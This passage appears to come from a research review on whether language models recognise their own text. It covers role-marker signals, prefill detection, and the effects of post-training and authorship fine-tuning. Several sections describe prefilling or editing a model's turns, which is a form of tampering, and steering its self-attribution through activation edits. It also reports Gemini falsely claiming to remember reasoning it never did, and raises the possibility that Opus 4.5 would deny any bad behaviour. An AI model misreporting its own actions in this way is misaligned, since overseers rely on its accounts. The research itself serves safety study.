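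Models may also have no single internal signal of authorship to base their answers on. In the Gemma and Qwen models, a classifier that Laubrock trained on activations for newspaper articles put the chat messages in the wrong order. Ackerman and Panickssery's directions also varied with the kind of text. Directions from different sets of summaries had a cosine similarity of 0.85 or more, where 1 means identical, but their similarity to the direction from SAD continuations was only about 0.5. A model that learned what its writing looks like from one kind of text could therefore do worse than chance on another kind.

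## Recognising one's own turns in a conversation

In an ordinary chat, the Assistant marker labels a model's earlier replies as its own, so the model doesn't need to recognise them by their style. However, the label can be wrong if someone has prefilled or edited a reply. Some researchers have tested whether models use the label, and others have tested whether models notice when it is false.

### The same message in three roles

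Li and colleagues tested the role label by itself. They wrote 150 neutral descriptions of about 50 to 65 tokens, such as a note on the entries on a ledger page, and put each one in an Assistant, a User and a System message. A user then asked whether the AI assistant, the user or the system had written the message. The message and question were identical in all three versions, so the answers could differ only because of how the chat template presented each role.

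The models had not written any of these messages, so the test measures recognition of an assigned role, not of authorship. A model that noticed the ledger note was unlike its own writing would have good reason to deny writing it, but would get a lower score for doing so.

Li and colleagues use a comparison with animals to distinguish two levels of self-recognition. The lower level is marking signals as self-produced. When an animal acts, its nervous system also sends a copy of the command, called a corollary discharge, to its senses, which can then discount the sensations the action causes. The higher level is recognising oneself in a mirror, as chimpanzees, elephants, dolphins and magpies have reportedly done.

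The equivalent of the lower level is a self-index, an internal difference that marks a message as belonging to the model's own role. To look for one, the researchers measured how far apart the activations for the three versions of a message were. If D is the distance between two versions, and A, U and S stand for Assistant, User and System, the ratio for the Assistant version is

R_A = D_US / [(D_AU + D_AS) / 2].

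Suppose the User and System versions are 2 units apart and the Assistant version is 8 units from each. R_A is then 2 / 8, or 0.25, while the ratios for User and System are both 8 / 5, or 1.6. The low R_A shows that the Assistant version stands apart from the other two. Li and colleagues say that a layer carries the index if R_A is the smallest of the three ratios for at least 80% of the held-out texts. A model has a self-index if at least one layer beyond the first third of its depth carries it.

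At the higher level, the model answers the question correctly. A model counts as recognising its messages if it answers "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for Assistant messages than for messages from either of the other roles.

Of 25 models with public weights, 13 had a self-index. Seven of these recognised their own messages, and none of the other 12 models did. If the two properties were unrelated, the chance that all seven would be among the 13 would be C(13,7) / C(25,7) = 1,716 / 480,700, or about 0.4%.

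These categories hide a wide range of scores. The following models all reasoned in writing before they answered.

| | Layers that carry the index on the message text | "You" for Assistant messages | "You" for other messages, at most | Recognises its messages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 25 of 36 | 97% | 0% | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64 of 64 | 96% | 0% | Yes |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 64 of 64 | 17% | 5% | Yes |
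| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 40 of 40 | 9% | 0% | No |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 60 | 3% | 0% | No |

Only four of the seven models that passed the threshold for recognising their own messages claimed more than half of their Assistant messages. EXAONE passed despite denying most of its messages, and GLM-4.6V-Flash narrowly missed the threshold. These scores are low, given that the prompt contains the answer. Part of the reason may be that the Assistant message opened the conversation, which rarely happens in real chats. Gemma 4 31B did recognise its messages when they answered a user's request instead.

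The index also affected how models processed a message even when nobody asked about it. Li and colleagues measured how much a model's next-token predictions changed when the same text moved between the User, System and Assistant roles. In a typical model that recognised its messages, the Assistant version differed from the others about five times as much as the User and System versions differed from each other. In a typical model with neither level, it differed about half as much.

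The comparison with animals is limited because a cricket's corollary discharge comes from the act of chirping and accompanies only the cricket's own chirps. The self-index comes from the role marker, so anyone can make it appear on text the model never produced by labelling that text with the marker.

### Editing the mark

To find out whether models use the index to answer, Li and colleagues edited it directly. At each layer they found the eight directions along which the Assistant and User versions of a text differed most. They then replaced an Assistant message's values along these directions with those the same text had as a User message, or did the reverse, and left the rest of the activations unchanged.

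The test covered six of the models that recognised their messages, one of them both with and without written reasoning. Removing the index cut the rate of "you" answers to 7% or less in every case. Adding it to a User message made every model answer "you" more often, though by very different amounts. Without written reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B normally answered "you" for 80% of Assistant messages and 4% of User messages. Adding the index to the User messages raised their rate to about 53%, closing 65% of the gap. In GLM-5.3-Flash, the same edit closed only 9% of its gap.

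After the edits, the models could still report the last number in the message and multiply two unrelated numbers at least 93% of the time, and edits along random directions had much smaller effects, so the edits did not simply damage the models.

Models use the index even when nobody asks them about authorship, as Li and colleagues showed with a number-guessing game. One message said that its writer had chosen a secret number. The model should invite the user to guess if this was an Assistant message, and guess the number itself if it was a User message. With no edits, gpt-oss-120b always played the correct role. After the researchers removed the index from the Assistant message, the model always guessed instead of inviting the user to guess.

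The results for other models were less clear. For Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, removing the index had no effect on the game, and adding it to a User message changed which role the model played in 5% to 25% of games, depending on the instructions. EXAONE and another model could not play even without edits, because they usually acted as if they had chosen the number, no matter who made the announcement.

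It is also uncertain what the index represents. Many chat templates add something to Assistant messages besides the role name, such as an empty block where the model's reasoning would go. In the main test, all seven models that recognised their messages had templates of this kind. When the researchers removed the empty block from Qwen3.8-27B's messages, the rate at which it answered "you" without reasoning fell from 79% to 10%, and the index disappeared from all but a few early layers. With reasoning, the model still answered "you" for 63% of its messages. Recognition fell much less in the two gpt-oss models when the researchers hid the extra formatting from them.

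Li and colleagues reply that adding the index makes a model claim a User message as its own, even though User messages lack this formatting. But they copied the index's values from an Assistant message that had the formatting, so the values could still represent "a message with this formatting". Gemma 4 31B provides better evidence, because its template adds only the role name to Assistant messages. Formatting therefore isn't necessary for recognition, although some models depend on it heavily.

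A model can also keep track of who said what without a fixed mark for itself. *Slot Machines* (2026) examined how a model remembers several characters mentioned in a conversation. One part of the model's activations represented a character that the current speaker had mentioned earlier, whether that speaker was the assistant or the user. The researchers found no part reserved for the assistant. This doesn't contradict the evidence for a self-index, because remembering who mentioned a character is a different task from marking a whole message.

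Actual authorship seems to matter as well as the role. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code and other actions for correctness or risk. The models often rated the same action more favourably when it appeared in their own turn than when a user presented it. Telling a model that it had written the action made little difference. The effect was strongest when the model had produced the action itself, and it shrank or vanished when another model's action was put in the same turn. Since the role was the same in both cases, the models must have been responding to something else about their own work.

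### Comparing a reply with an earlier intention

To detect that a prefill is falsely labelled as its own writing, a model has to compare the text with what it would have written. It could work out what it would have written again from the conversation, or retrieve what it computed before the reply began. Only the second method uses a record of its earlier intention.

Lindsey tried to separate the two in his experiment with the planted word "bread". He ran it on 50 pairs of sentences and words. For each pair, Claude Opus 4.1 read the sentence and had to give the first word that came to mind, and Lindsey replaced its answer with the word from the pair.

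When Lindsey added the planted word's activation pattern while the model read the sentence, the model became more likely to say that it had meant the word. A pattern for an unrelated word did not have the same effect. When Lindsey added the right pattern after the planted reply, during the question about it, the model kept calling the word an accident. The model was therefore drawing on activations from before the reply, not just reacting to the idea of bread being present when it answered.

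The model's claim to have intended a word depended on its internal state, but the model made up its explanation of why the word had come to mind.

The experiment does not rule out that the added pattern changed how the model interpreted the sentence, in which case working out the answer again would also have produced "bread". To check that the pattern had not overwritten the sentence, Lindsey measured whether the model could still copy it out. But a model could copy a sentence word for word and still associate it with bread.

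The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in many other Claude models. In Opus 4.1 it peaked in a layer slightly past the middle of the network. Lindsey's other tests, which asked the model to report a concept planted in its activations, worked best at a layer about two-thirds of the way through, but that layer showed no effect in this test. So checking a reply against an intention is probably a separate ability from noticing a planted concept.

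Other work supports the general idea that a model can consult its earlier states. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token in a cache, which it uses when processing later tokens. *Latent Introspection* (2026) planted a concept in this cache early in a conversation and stopped interfering before asking the model about it. Given a document explaining how such access could work, the model detected the planted concept in 39.9% of cases, with false alarms in 0.8%. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated Lindsey's planted-thought test on open models. The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, but some evidence of introspection remained after several controls.

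### How Llama reports a prefill

G. and Lindsey tested whether Llama 3.1 70B could explicitly report prefills. They reused their pairs of prompts, such as one that asks for any food and one that asks for haggis. The model had to answer and then report whether someone else had supplied the beginning of its answer. When the researchers asked for any food and supplied an opening about haggis, the model usually identified the opening as prefilled. On the five topics where short prefills worked reliably, it gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

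The researchers then replaced the cached results for the user's request with those from the haggis prompt. The stored request now matched the answer, and the probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth. When the model had freely chosen a food, swapping in the haggis cache could also make it report a prefill that had never happened. This worked at some point in the conversation for all eight topics they tried.

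The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer, just before its verdict. The model must therefore make the comparison when it has to report, not while it writes. Explicit reports differ in this way from the drop in entropy on a model's own text, which occurs as the model reads each word.

In a further test, G. and Lindsey split the effect of the swap into the part along the directions for entropy and surprise and the remainder. Adding only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the remainder changed it as much as the full swap did. A model can thus be less certain after a prefill and report the prefill without using that uncertainty.

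G. and Lindsey conclude that the model compares its answer with a stored intention. However, the swap replaced the whole stored request, including what the user had asked for, so Llama might instead have judged whether the answer fitted the request. Anyone who read "Describe haggis" followed by a paragraph about pizza would suspect that something was wrong, even without knowing what the writer intended.

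The verdicts before the swap are harder to explain this way, because haggis is a good answer to a request for any food. Llama seems to have had information that it would have chosen a different food, but it could have recomputed this from the request. The experiment is stronger evidence that explicit reports have their own mechanism than it is for a memory of an intention.

### Flagging a prefill and reverting from it

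In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured how often models notice prefills. They used harmless choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games, because a model might reject harmful text regardless of who wrote it. From 1,527 questions, they kept those that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings. This left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5.

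The researchers then planted text in one of three places: a piece of reasoning, the first 25 or so words of the answer, or a complete earlier turn. Some planted text argued for the option the model normally preferred and some argued against it. To measure flagging, the researchers let the model continue and then asked it whether all of its text was its own. To measure reverting, they recorded whether the model ended up with its usual preference despite planted text that argued against it.

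When the planted text opposed its preference, Opus 4.5 flagged 34% of the reasoning, 35% of the opening words and 9% of the earlier turns. It never flagged an answer that really was its own. Its balanced accuracy for the opening words is therefore

(35% + 100%) / 2 = 67.5%,

or about 68%. For the earlier turns it is (9% + 100%) / 2, or about 55%. The same score of 68% could also come from a model that flagged 68% of prefills and 32% of its own answers. Opus 4.5 is very different from that model. It misses most prefills, but when it flags one in this test, it is right.

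These rates depend on how the researchers ask. The standard question mentioned tampering, and models had to answer it without reasoning first. When Opus 4.5 could reason first, its balanced accuracy on planted reasoning rose to 96%. When the question didn't mention tampering, its accuracy fell. On the standard question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 89% of planted reasoning and 66% of opening words, more than Opus did, with a few false alarms. Four of the eight models almost never flagged anything.

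Flagging and reverting often came apart. The table shows all four combinations for Opus 4.5 when the planted text opposed its preference.

| | Planted reasoning | Planted opening words | Planted earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged it and reverted | 23% | 7% | 5% |
| Flagged it but went along with it | 11% | 28% | 4% |
| Reverted without flagging it | 25% | 12% | 28% |
| Neither | 41% | 53% | 63% |

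In one trial, the planted answer was that Opus 4.5 preferred a manicured lawn to a wildflower garden. Opus 4.5 switched to the wildflower garden and said its first answer had leaned towards what people conventionally value. It reverted to its real preference but accepted the planted answer as its own earlier opinion. A person who changes their mind behaves the same way, so reverting alone is not evidence that a model knows who wrote the text.

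The two responses also depend on different features of the text. Opus 4.5 flags text mostly because of its style and reverts mostly because the text argues against its preference. When another model rewrote the planted text in its own style, keeping the argument the same, the odds that Opus 4.5 would flag it rose by a factor of 4.7, while the odds of reverting showed little consistent change. When the text argued against Opus 4.5's preference instead of for it, the odds of flagging rose by a factor of only 1.7, but the odds of reverting rose by a factor of 32.

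This explains how a model can change course without flagging the text, or flag it without changing course. When the text expresses an opinion Opus doesn't hold, but in a voice close to its own, Opus reverts without flagging it. An unfamiliar voice can lead Opus to flag the text even if it has no strong reason to change course. An opening that stops mid-sentence probably also makes the model more likely to finish the thought, which would explain why it so often went along with the planted opening words.

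Wang and colleagues found that reverting and flagging diverged most on questions about ethics and an AI's own goals. After planted reasoning on these topics, Opus 4.5 reverted 87% of the time, compared with 49% for the harmless choices, but its balanced accuracy at flagging fell from 67% to 53%. Its replies attributed the problem to the question or described the planted text as the model's own mistake, and almost never attributed the text to someone else.

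Models that rarely flag prefills may need a larger difference in style to do so. Gemma 3 27B flagged 1% of prefills written in capital letters and 33% of those in pirate dialect, but 96% of those in a cutesy internet style. DeepSeek V3 flagged 8% of the cutesy prefills and none of the others.

The reasons Opus gave varied with the kind of prefill. For opening words, it usually mentioned an unfamiliar voice or a claim to experiences it doesn't have, such as tasting sweets. For planted reasoning, 97% of its explanations mentioned unusual structure, mainly a visible block of thinking in the answer. These explanations may not reveal the real cause, because Opus did not flag its own unaltered answers, even though some contained the same kind of block.

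### Misleading cues in agent transcripts

An AI agent's record is much longer than a chat reply and contains commands, error messages and test results. These give a model more clues to authorship, many of which have little to do with writing style. Wang and colleagues collected 17,835 transcripts of coding tasks, simulated agent tasks and everyday chats. Six models judged whether the assistant turns were their own. The table gives the balanced accuracy of four of these models on the basic version of the question.

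| | Coding tasks | Simulated agent tasks | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 50% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 73% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 53% | 50% |

Opus 4.5 did well only on code, and GPT-5.2 did well on everything else. A general ability to recognise one's own work would not produce this pattern. The wording of the question mattered just as much. Asking the models to reason before answering lowered Opus 4.5's score on coding tasks from 80% to 52% and raised Opus 4.6's from 54% to 78%.

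Task success is one misleading cue for self-recognition. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to identify a coding transcript as their own if the solution had worked. In one case, Gemini identified a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its own and falsely said that it remembered the whole thinking process.

This resembles the quality heuristic in authorship tests, and it can push a score below chance. Suppose a model solves 60% of its coding tasks and other models solve 70% of theirs. If the model claims every transcript in which the code worked and denies writing the rest, it is right about 60% of its own transcripts and 30% of the others, which gives a balanced accuracy of 45%.

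Formatting is another misleading cue. When the researchers reloaded saved transcripts, their software sometimes added a tag to GPT-5.2's messages that was visible to the models but not to people viewing the transcripts. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tag as a reason to deny writing a message, arguing that it would not put hidden data in its replies. This answer was correct, but only because the software had happened to add the tag. Removing the tags changed Opus's attribution rate by 24 percentage points on chats and by about 8 points in the opposite direction on coding tasks.

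A high rate of denial can also be hard to interpret. In transcripts where an agent had already done something seriously wrong, Opus 4.5 correctly denied having written the earlier turns, which came from other models, 88% of the time. But the researchers had no comparable transcripts in which Opus itself had misbehaved, so they could not tell whether it recognised that the text was not its own or would deny any bad behaviour.

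To remove differences between tasks, Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same set of existing conversations, some with one assistant turn replaced. Opus 4.6 did best, rating a randomly chosen replacement as more suspicious than a randomly chosen original about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The originals came from public collections, not from the models being tested, so the test measures how well a model spots a turn that doesn't belong, which it can do without recognising any text as its own. When asked only to continue the conversations, the models almost never mentioned the replaced turn, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

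## How self-recognition changes with model size and post-training

Post-training changes self-recognition more consistently than model size does. Some measures rise with size, while others barely rise. Three comparisons of base models with their post-trained versions found signs of self-recognition only after post-training. Post-training can also change how readily a model claims a text as its own, which is easy to mistake for a change in ability.

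### Larger models

G. and Lindsey tested eleven chat models in four size classes, with about 2, 8, 30 and 70 billion weights. They measured each model's entropy (how widely it spreads its probability over the next token) on its own answers to 20 questions and on answers by a fixed set of larger models. At 2 billion weights there was almost no difference, and entropy was sometimes slightly higher on the model's own text. The gap grew with each size class, and at 70 billion weights entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on the model's own text. For comparison, going from 50–50 odds between two words to 90–10 lowers entropy by 0.37 nats.

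The questions and comparison texts were the same for every model, and one family, Qwen 2.5, appeared in all four classes, but the models' own texts varied with model size. The smallest models' answers were compared with text from models at least ten times larger, and that text may be easier to predict because it is more coherent. Comparing each model with others of its own size would be fairer.

Li and colleagues found a weaker relationship between size and how models handle messages in the Assistant role. They assigned each of 25 models level 0 if it had no self-index, level 1 if it had only a self-index, and level 2 if it also recognized its own messages. The level had a correlation of 0.42 with the total number of weights, but only 0.09 with the number used for each token, which is smaller than the total in mixture-of-experts models because they activate only part of the network at a time.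 Among the 16 models with published scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the level had a correlation of 0.07 with the score.

Two models with 9 billion parameters had the index at every layer, while five models with 27 to 36 billion parameters had it at none. Based on comparisons within a model family, both size and training might matter.

| | Total weights | Layers that carry the index on the message text | "You" for Assistant messages, with reasoning |
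|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 20 of 24 | 78% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 25 of 36 | 97% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 13 of 64 | 2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 6 of 64 | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 64 of 64 | 96% |

The three Qwen models have the same architecture, so neither size nor architecture explains why only the newest has a self-index. The older two show signs of one in only a few layers, which are too early in the network to count. Li and colleagues conjecture that the index forms when developers use reinforcement learning to train a model as an agent, since an agent has to distinguish its own records from tool results and user input. They have not compared a model before and after such training.

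The chat template also changed. Qwen3.8 puts an empty reasoning block in Assistant messages, and the two older models do not. With reasoning turned on, removing this block still left the index on 51 of Qwen3.8's 64 layers, so the template is probably not the whole explanation.

The two studies can disagree about the effect of size because they measure different things. A model can have lower entropy on its own text only if it predicts its own wording well enough for its entropy to rise on another assistant's wording, and larger models predict text better. A self-index only requires the model to respond to a role marker, which a small model can learn to do if its training makes the marker useful. A model doesn't need either ability to answer questions on science tests.

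### Better writers or better judges

More capable models also do better on authorship tests. St. Amand and colleagues found that accuracy on pairs of texts correlated with a model's Arena Elo score at 0.58 to 0.80, depending on the kind of text. For single texts, the correlation was 0.29 to 0.65.

The quality heuristic partly explains this, because stronger models write better answers. The table estimates how much this matters for the three sizes of Llama 3.1. It uses the straight-line fit described earlier, in which accuracy on pairs changes by 15 percentage points for every 100 Elo points between judge and author.

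| | Arena Elo | Predicted accuracy against GPT-4.1 (Elo 1413) | Predicted accuracy against an equally rated author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1211 | 34% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1293 | 44% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1346 | 42% | 52% |

Against GPT-4.1, the smallest model looks the worst at recognising itself, but it looks the best after the adjustment for quality. With single texts, the adjusted scores of 55%, 53% and 57% show no clear trend. Other families are no more consistent. On pairs, GPT-4o Mini gets 58% and GPT-4o gets 56%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gets 44% and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash gets 57%.

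The apparent decline with size in Llama may come from the method. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rating in the study, and its closest rated rival was 82 points above it, so its score against an equally rated rival is an extrapolation. Accuracy must lie between 0 and 100%, so the true relationship must flatten when the rival is much stronger or much weaker. A straight line would then overestimate the weakest model's score against an equal and underestimate the strongest model's. The Llama results are therefore only weak evidence that size doesn't improve self-recognition, and no evidence that it does.

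Telling AI text from human text is a different skill from recognizing one's own text. Desai and colleagues found that it correlates closely with general capability, at 0.94 across 61 models. A larger model could therefore do better on any authorship test that uses human text for comparison, without getting better at recognizing its own style.

### Base and chat versions of the same model

Ackerman and Panickssery compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B, which have the same size and architecture. They ran the single-text test on texts from SAD and three other sources. The scores again show how often "yes" was more probable after the model's own text than after the human one.

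| Source of the texts | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| CNN summaries | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| XSUM summaries | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Dolly (Wikipedia tasks) | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| SAD continuations | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The chat model did better than chance on every source except Dolly. The base model did not do better than chance on any source, and it also failed when it had to choose between two texts.

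Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the chat model's self-recognition to its experience with its own outputs. They argue that familiarity with human writing should help the base model just as much, and they also point to text length. Both models tended to write longer summaries than people do. Before the researchers trimmed the texts, the chat model treated greater length as a sign of its own work, while the base model treated it as a sign that someone else had written the text. The base model used a real difference in the wrong direction, so the chat model probably learned the right one in post-training.

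Because a base model's own text may be harder to recognise, the researchers also asked the base model to distinguish the chat model's text from human text. The base model had little or no ability to do that either. The chat model may still have learned how assistants write in general rather than how it writes itself.

### Olmo 3 stage by stage

Olmo 3's developers released a version from each stage of training, so G. and Lindsey could follow the 32-billion-parameter model from the base version through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning (RL). They gave each version its own answers and a fixed set of answers by other models. The table shows whether each version's entropy was lower or higher on its own text than on the other models' text.

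| Version | In an Assistant message | In a User message | Without a chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | About the same | About the same | About the same |
| After SFT | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| After DPO | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| After RL | Lower, with a larger gap | Lower, with a larger gap | Lower, with a larger gap |

After SFT, the model's advantage on its own text depended on the Assistant marker. SFT trains the model to write only in that role, so it might have learned to be confident only there. After DPO, the advantage no longer depended on the marker. G. and Lindsey suggest that training on preferences may generalise more widely than training on prediction, but they did not test this. RL increased the advantage, mostly outside the Assistant role.

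Olmo's own answers changed between training stages, while the questions, the architecture and the other models' answers stayed the same. A stage could therefore widen the gap by making Olmo's prose more predictable, without changing how the model reads text. The earlier comparison of Llama 3.1 70B with its base version had the opposite weakness, because both versions read the same texts but only the chat version had written any of them. Neither base model showed an advantage, so the two results support each other. A better test would have every version of Olmo read every other version's answers.

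### From many characters to one

G. and Lindsey explain these results with an idea they trace to the essay *Simulators* (2022), by a writer known as Janus. On this view, a base model is a simulator that can continue the text of any character in its training data and has no identity of its own.

A simulator gains nothing from recognising its own text, because in pretraining the next word always comes from the document. The model predicts best when the probability it gives each word matches how likely that word is to come next. If a forecast has a 60% chance of continuing with "rain" and a 40% chance of continuing with "snow", a model that gives "rain" more than 60% will make worse predictions on average.

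Post-training usually trains the model only on the Assistant's words, and it may favour replies because they are correct or because people prefer them, rather than because they are likely. An assistant that settles on one good answer may then earn more reward than one that varies its answers as much as the public would. G. and Lindsey call this change a move from simulation to enaction, in which the model treats the Assistant's words as its own actions.

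Some of their results fit this account. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote and read as eight different characters, its entropy was lowest when the writer and the reader were the same character, and lowest of all when both were the default Assistant. This pattern was much weaker in the base model. The chat model also represented most measures of surprise and entropy along much the same directions as the base model when it read web pages, but along very different directions when it read its own replies. Post-training seems to have added something new to how the model handles its own text, while leaving its handling of other people's text mostly unchanged.

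But a simulator could also produce these results. If post-training gives a model far more practice with one character, the model will predict that character best. Evidence for enaction would have to show that the model responds to having sampled the words itself, not only to their familiarity.

### Learning from other writers' text

The advantage appears after SFT, but it is not obvious how SFT or DPO could teach a model to react differently to its own replies, since both typically use replies that the model did not write.

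A model's own text may be predictable to it even without training on that text, partly because the model samples it from its own predictions. SFT gives the model a narrower style of answering, which its own replies follow closely and another assistant's replies depart from in places. Lower entropy on its own text could then be a side effect of this more definite style.

G. and Lindsey propose that the effect then reinforces itself. In their account, post-training makes the model more confident in the Assistant role, so more of the words in its replies are unsurprising, and these words make its next predictions more confident still. They found the last step even in the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, where entropy fell as the text went on if sampling favoured likely words (a low temperature) and rose if it favoured unlikely ones.

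The earlier equation for surprise and entropy shows why. If a model gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, its entropy is 0.33 nats, but the likelier word has a surprise of only 0.11. Suppose the software always picks that word, and take the invented sensitivity of 0.3 used before, with β at zero. The change in entropy is then

0.3 × (0.11 − 0.33) / 0.33 = −0.2,

a fall of 20%. With ordinary sampling, the average surprise is 0.33 nats, so on average there is no change. The base model's entropy did in fact stay roughly flat under ordinary sampling.

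The base model's mechanism therefore cannot start the process by itself under ordinary sampling. Post-training has to add something, probably the unidentified factor that makes entropy fall in chats even after a word that is no more surprising than expected.

The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model RL-Zero could help separate the causes, because its developers applied RL directly to the base model, without SFT. If RL-Zero also had lower entropy on its own text, the effect would not require imitating other writers. G. and Lindsey did not test RL-Zero, and they note that training a model on its own outputs could produce a different kind of recognition.

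### Ability and willingness to claim a text

A model can fail an authorship test because it cannot distinguish its own texts from others, or because it answers "no" for all of them. Suppose the strength of a model's evidence that it wrote a text averages 1 for its own texts and 0 for others, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The model answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds some threshold.

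| Threshold for "yes" | Own texts claimed | Other texts claimed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (eager) | 98% | 84% | 57% |
| 0.5 (neutral) | 69% | 31% | 69% |
| 3 (reluctant) | 2% | 0.1% | 51% |

The model has the same evidence in every row, but in the last row it looks as if it has no ability at all.

The base version of Llama 3 8B claimed to have written nearly every text, while the chat version, asked without further context, denied writing any. Shown a recipe it had written, the chat model answered that its main function was conversation, not writing recipes. It considered that it might be the author only after the researchers told it this was possible. The two versions can still be compared, because Ackerman and Panickssery looked at the probability of "yes" on one text relative to another, and a general reluctance to claim authorship would lower both probabilities.

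Li and colleagues' results show why yes-or-no rates can mislead. Without written reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave "you" almost no probability for any message, but the probability was slightly higher for the Assistant version of 103 of the 150 texts. Without reasoning, GLM-4.6V-Flash answered "you" for about 55% of Assistant messages and 54% of others. With reasoning, those rates fell to 9% and 0%. Reasoning made the model far less likely to claim a message but slightly better at telling whose it was.

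Post-training may teach models to deny authorship when they are unsure. A text has many possible authors, so "no" is usually the safer answer, and training that penalises unsupported claims would encourage models to give it. This could explain why GPT-5 and several other models in Bai and colleagues' study almost never said they had written a text, and it may contribute to Claude Opus 4.5's frequent denials in agent transcripts. But none of these studies measured how often a model claims its own text after each stage of training.

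The closest evidence comes from Laubrock's human-or-AI test, in which the base and post-trained versions of six models received identical prompts. Post-training lowered d′, a measure of discrimination that does not depend on the decision threshold, by an average of 0.34, with declines in 14 of the 18 comparisons. The result varied with the prompt's wording, and only eight comparisons showed a decline with all three prompts Laubrock tried.

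The drop mostly came during SFT. On textbook summaries, Olmo 2's d′ fell from −0.12 to −0.50 after SFT and then hardly changed. So SFT can make a model's answers about authorship worse, although in Olmo 3, lower entropy on the model's own text also first appeared after SFT. The two studies used different models and questions, but the contrast fits the finding that models do not reliably use the information they have about a text when they answer.

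Post-training also changed how models used information about the share of AI texts. Laubrock told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. By Bayes' rule, going from 20% to 80% should raise the log-odds of "AI" by 2.77 nats for every text. The log-odds rose by less than that in the base models and by more in most of the post-trained models. If authorship questions work the same way, telling a chat model that half the texts are its own could make it claim many more texts without making it better at recognising its own.

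### Trends untested on frontier models

All of these comparisons between base and post-trained models use open-weight models, most with 70 billion parameters or fewer. Developers of the leading closed models generally do not release base versions or versions from each stage of training, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on those models. They also rarely publish parameter counts, so Elo scores serve as a rough substitute for size.

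The newest closed models that St. Amand and colleagues tested date from 2025. It is unknown whether the entropy advantage keeps growing beyond 70 billion parameters, or whether long reinforcement learning on agent tasks strengthens it. G. and Lindsey used short, simple questions, and they do not know whether the advantage holds in an agent's context, which alternates between the agent's own words and large amounts of text from tools and files.

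## Effects of training a model to recognise its text or to misattribute it

Ordinary post-training changes self-recognition only as a side effect. Researchers have also trained models directly on authorship questions, sometimes with false answers, to see whether this changes how a model judges its work, describes itself or behaves. Models learn the task easily and then tend to prefer whatever text they have learned to label as their own. There is weaker evidence that the training also makes a model's good behaviour harder to disrupt.

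### The 2024 fine-tuning experiment

Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of summaries of 500 news articles, rewarding answers that identified the model's own summary. Both models then recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time. Training on one news collection also improved recognition on another.

Models' preference for their own summaries increased nearly linearly with their ability to recognise them. To check that training had not simply improved their writing, models compared summaries written before and after training. Excluding runs that had damaged the writing, the average preference for the newer summaries was 0.46, where 0.5 means no preference.

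The link between recognition and preference also appeared within individual models, but training did not always strengthen it. For GPT-3.5 on XSUM articles, the rank correlation between the two (Kendall's τ) rose from 0.41 to 0.74 after training. At 0.74, about 87% of pairs of its judgements would fall in the same order whether sorted by the model's confidence that it wrote its summary or by its confidence that the summary is better, up from about 71% before training. For Llama 2, the correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.58.

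As a control, Panickssery and colleagues trained the models on length, vowel counts or readability, or to always answer "1" or answer at random. These models showed the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference, which the researchers take as evidence that fine-tuning did not distort it. But the result also suggests a more mundane explanation for the relationship. The authorship and preference questions both show two summaries and ask for a number, so a model that has learned to pick the longer summary may do so for both questions. If its own summaries are longer, both scores will rise together, although the model has learned nothing about authorship.

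### Transfer to other formats and kinds of text

St. Amand and colleagues trained three open models to recognise their own answers, using 100 prompts of one kind for each run. They then tested the models on formats and kinds of text absent from the training. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points. For the first four rows, the models had trained on everyday chat requests in formats other than the one tested. For the last four, they had trained on pairs in a user message, with kinds of text other than the one tested.

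| Tested on | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen 3.0 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, user message | +7 | +2 | +56 |
| Single, user message | +13 | −5 | +20 |
| Pairs, Assistant turns | +7 | +7 | +50 |
| Single, Assistant turn | +4 | 0 | +13 |
| Summaries | +32 | +7 | −17 |
| Code | 0 | −11 | +33 |
| Safety-sensitive questions | +54 | +22 | −28 |
| Everyday chat requests | +15 | +30 | +18 |

Most of the changes are positive, so the models learned more than how to answer one prompt. Qwen gained 56 points, so its accuracy must have started at 44% or lower. This means it had picked the other model's text more often than its own, and training may mostly have corrected which of the two styles it labelled as its own.

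Qwen also got worse on summaries and safety-sensitive questions. Features that identify a model's text in one kind of writing may be misleading in another. This would fit the earlier finding that Llama's internal directions for authorship differed between news summaries and other text.

### Learning to claim another model's text

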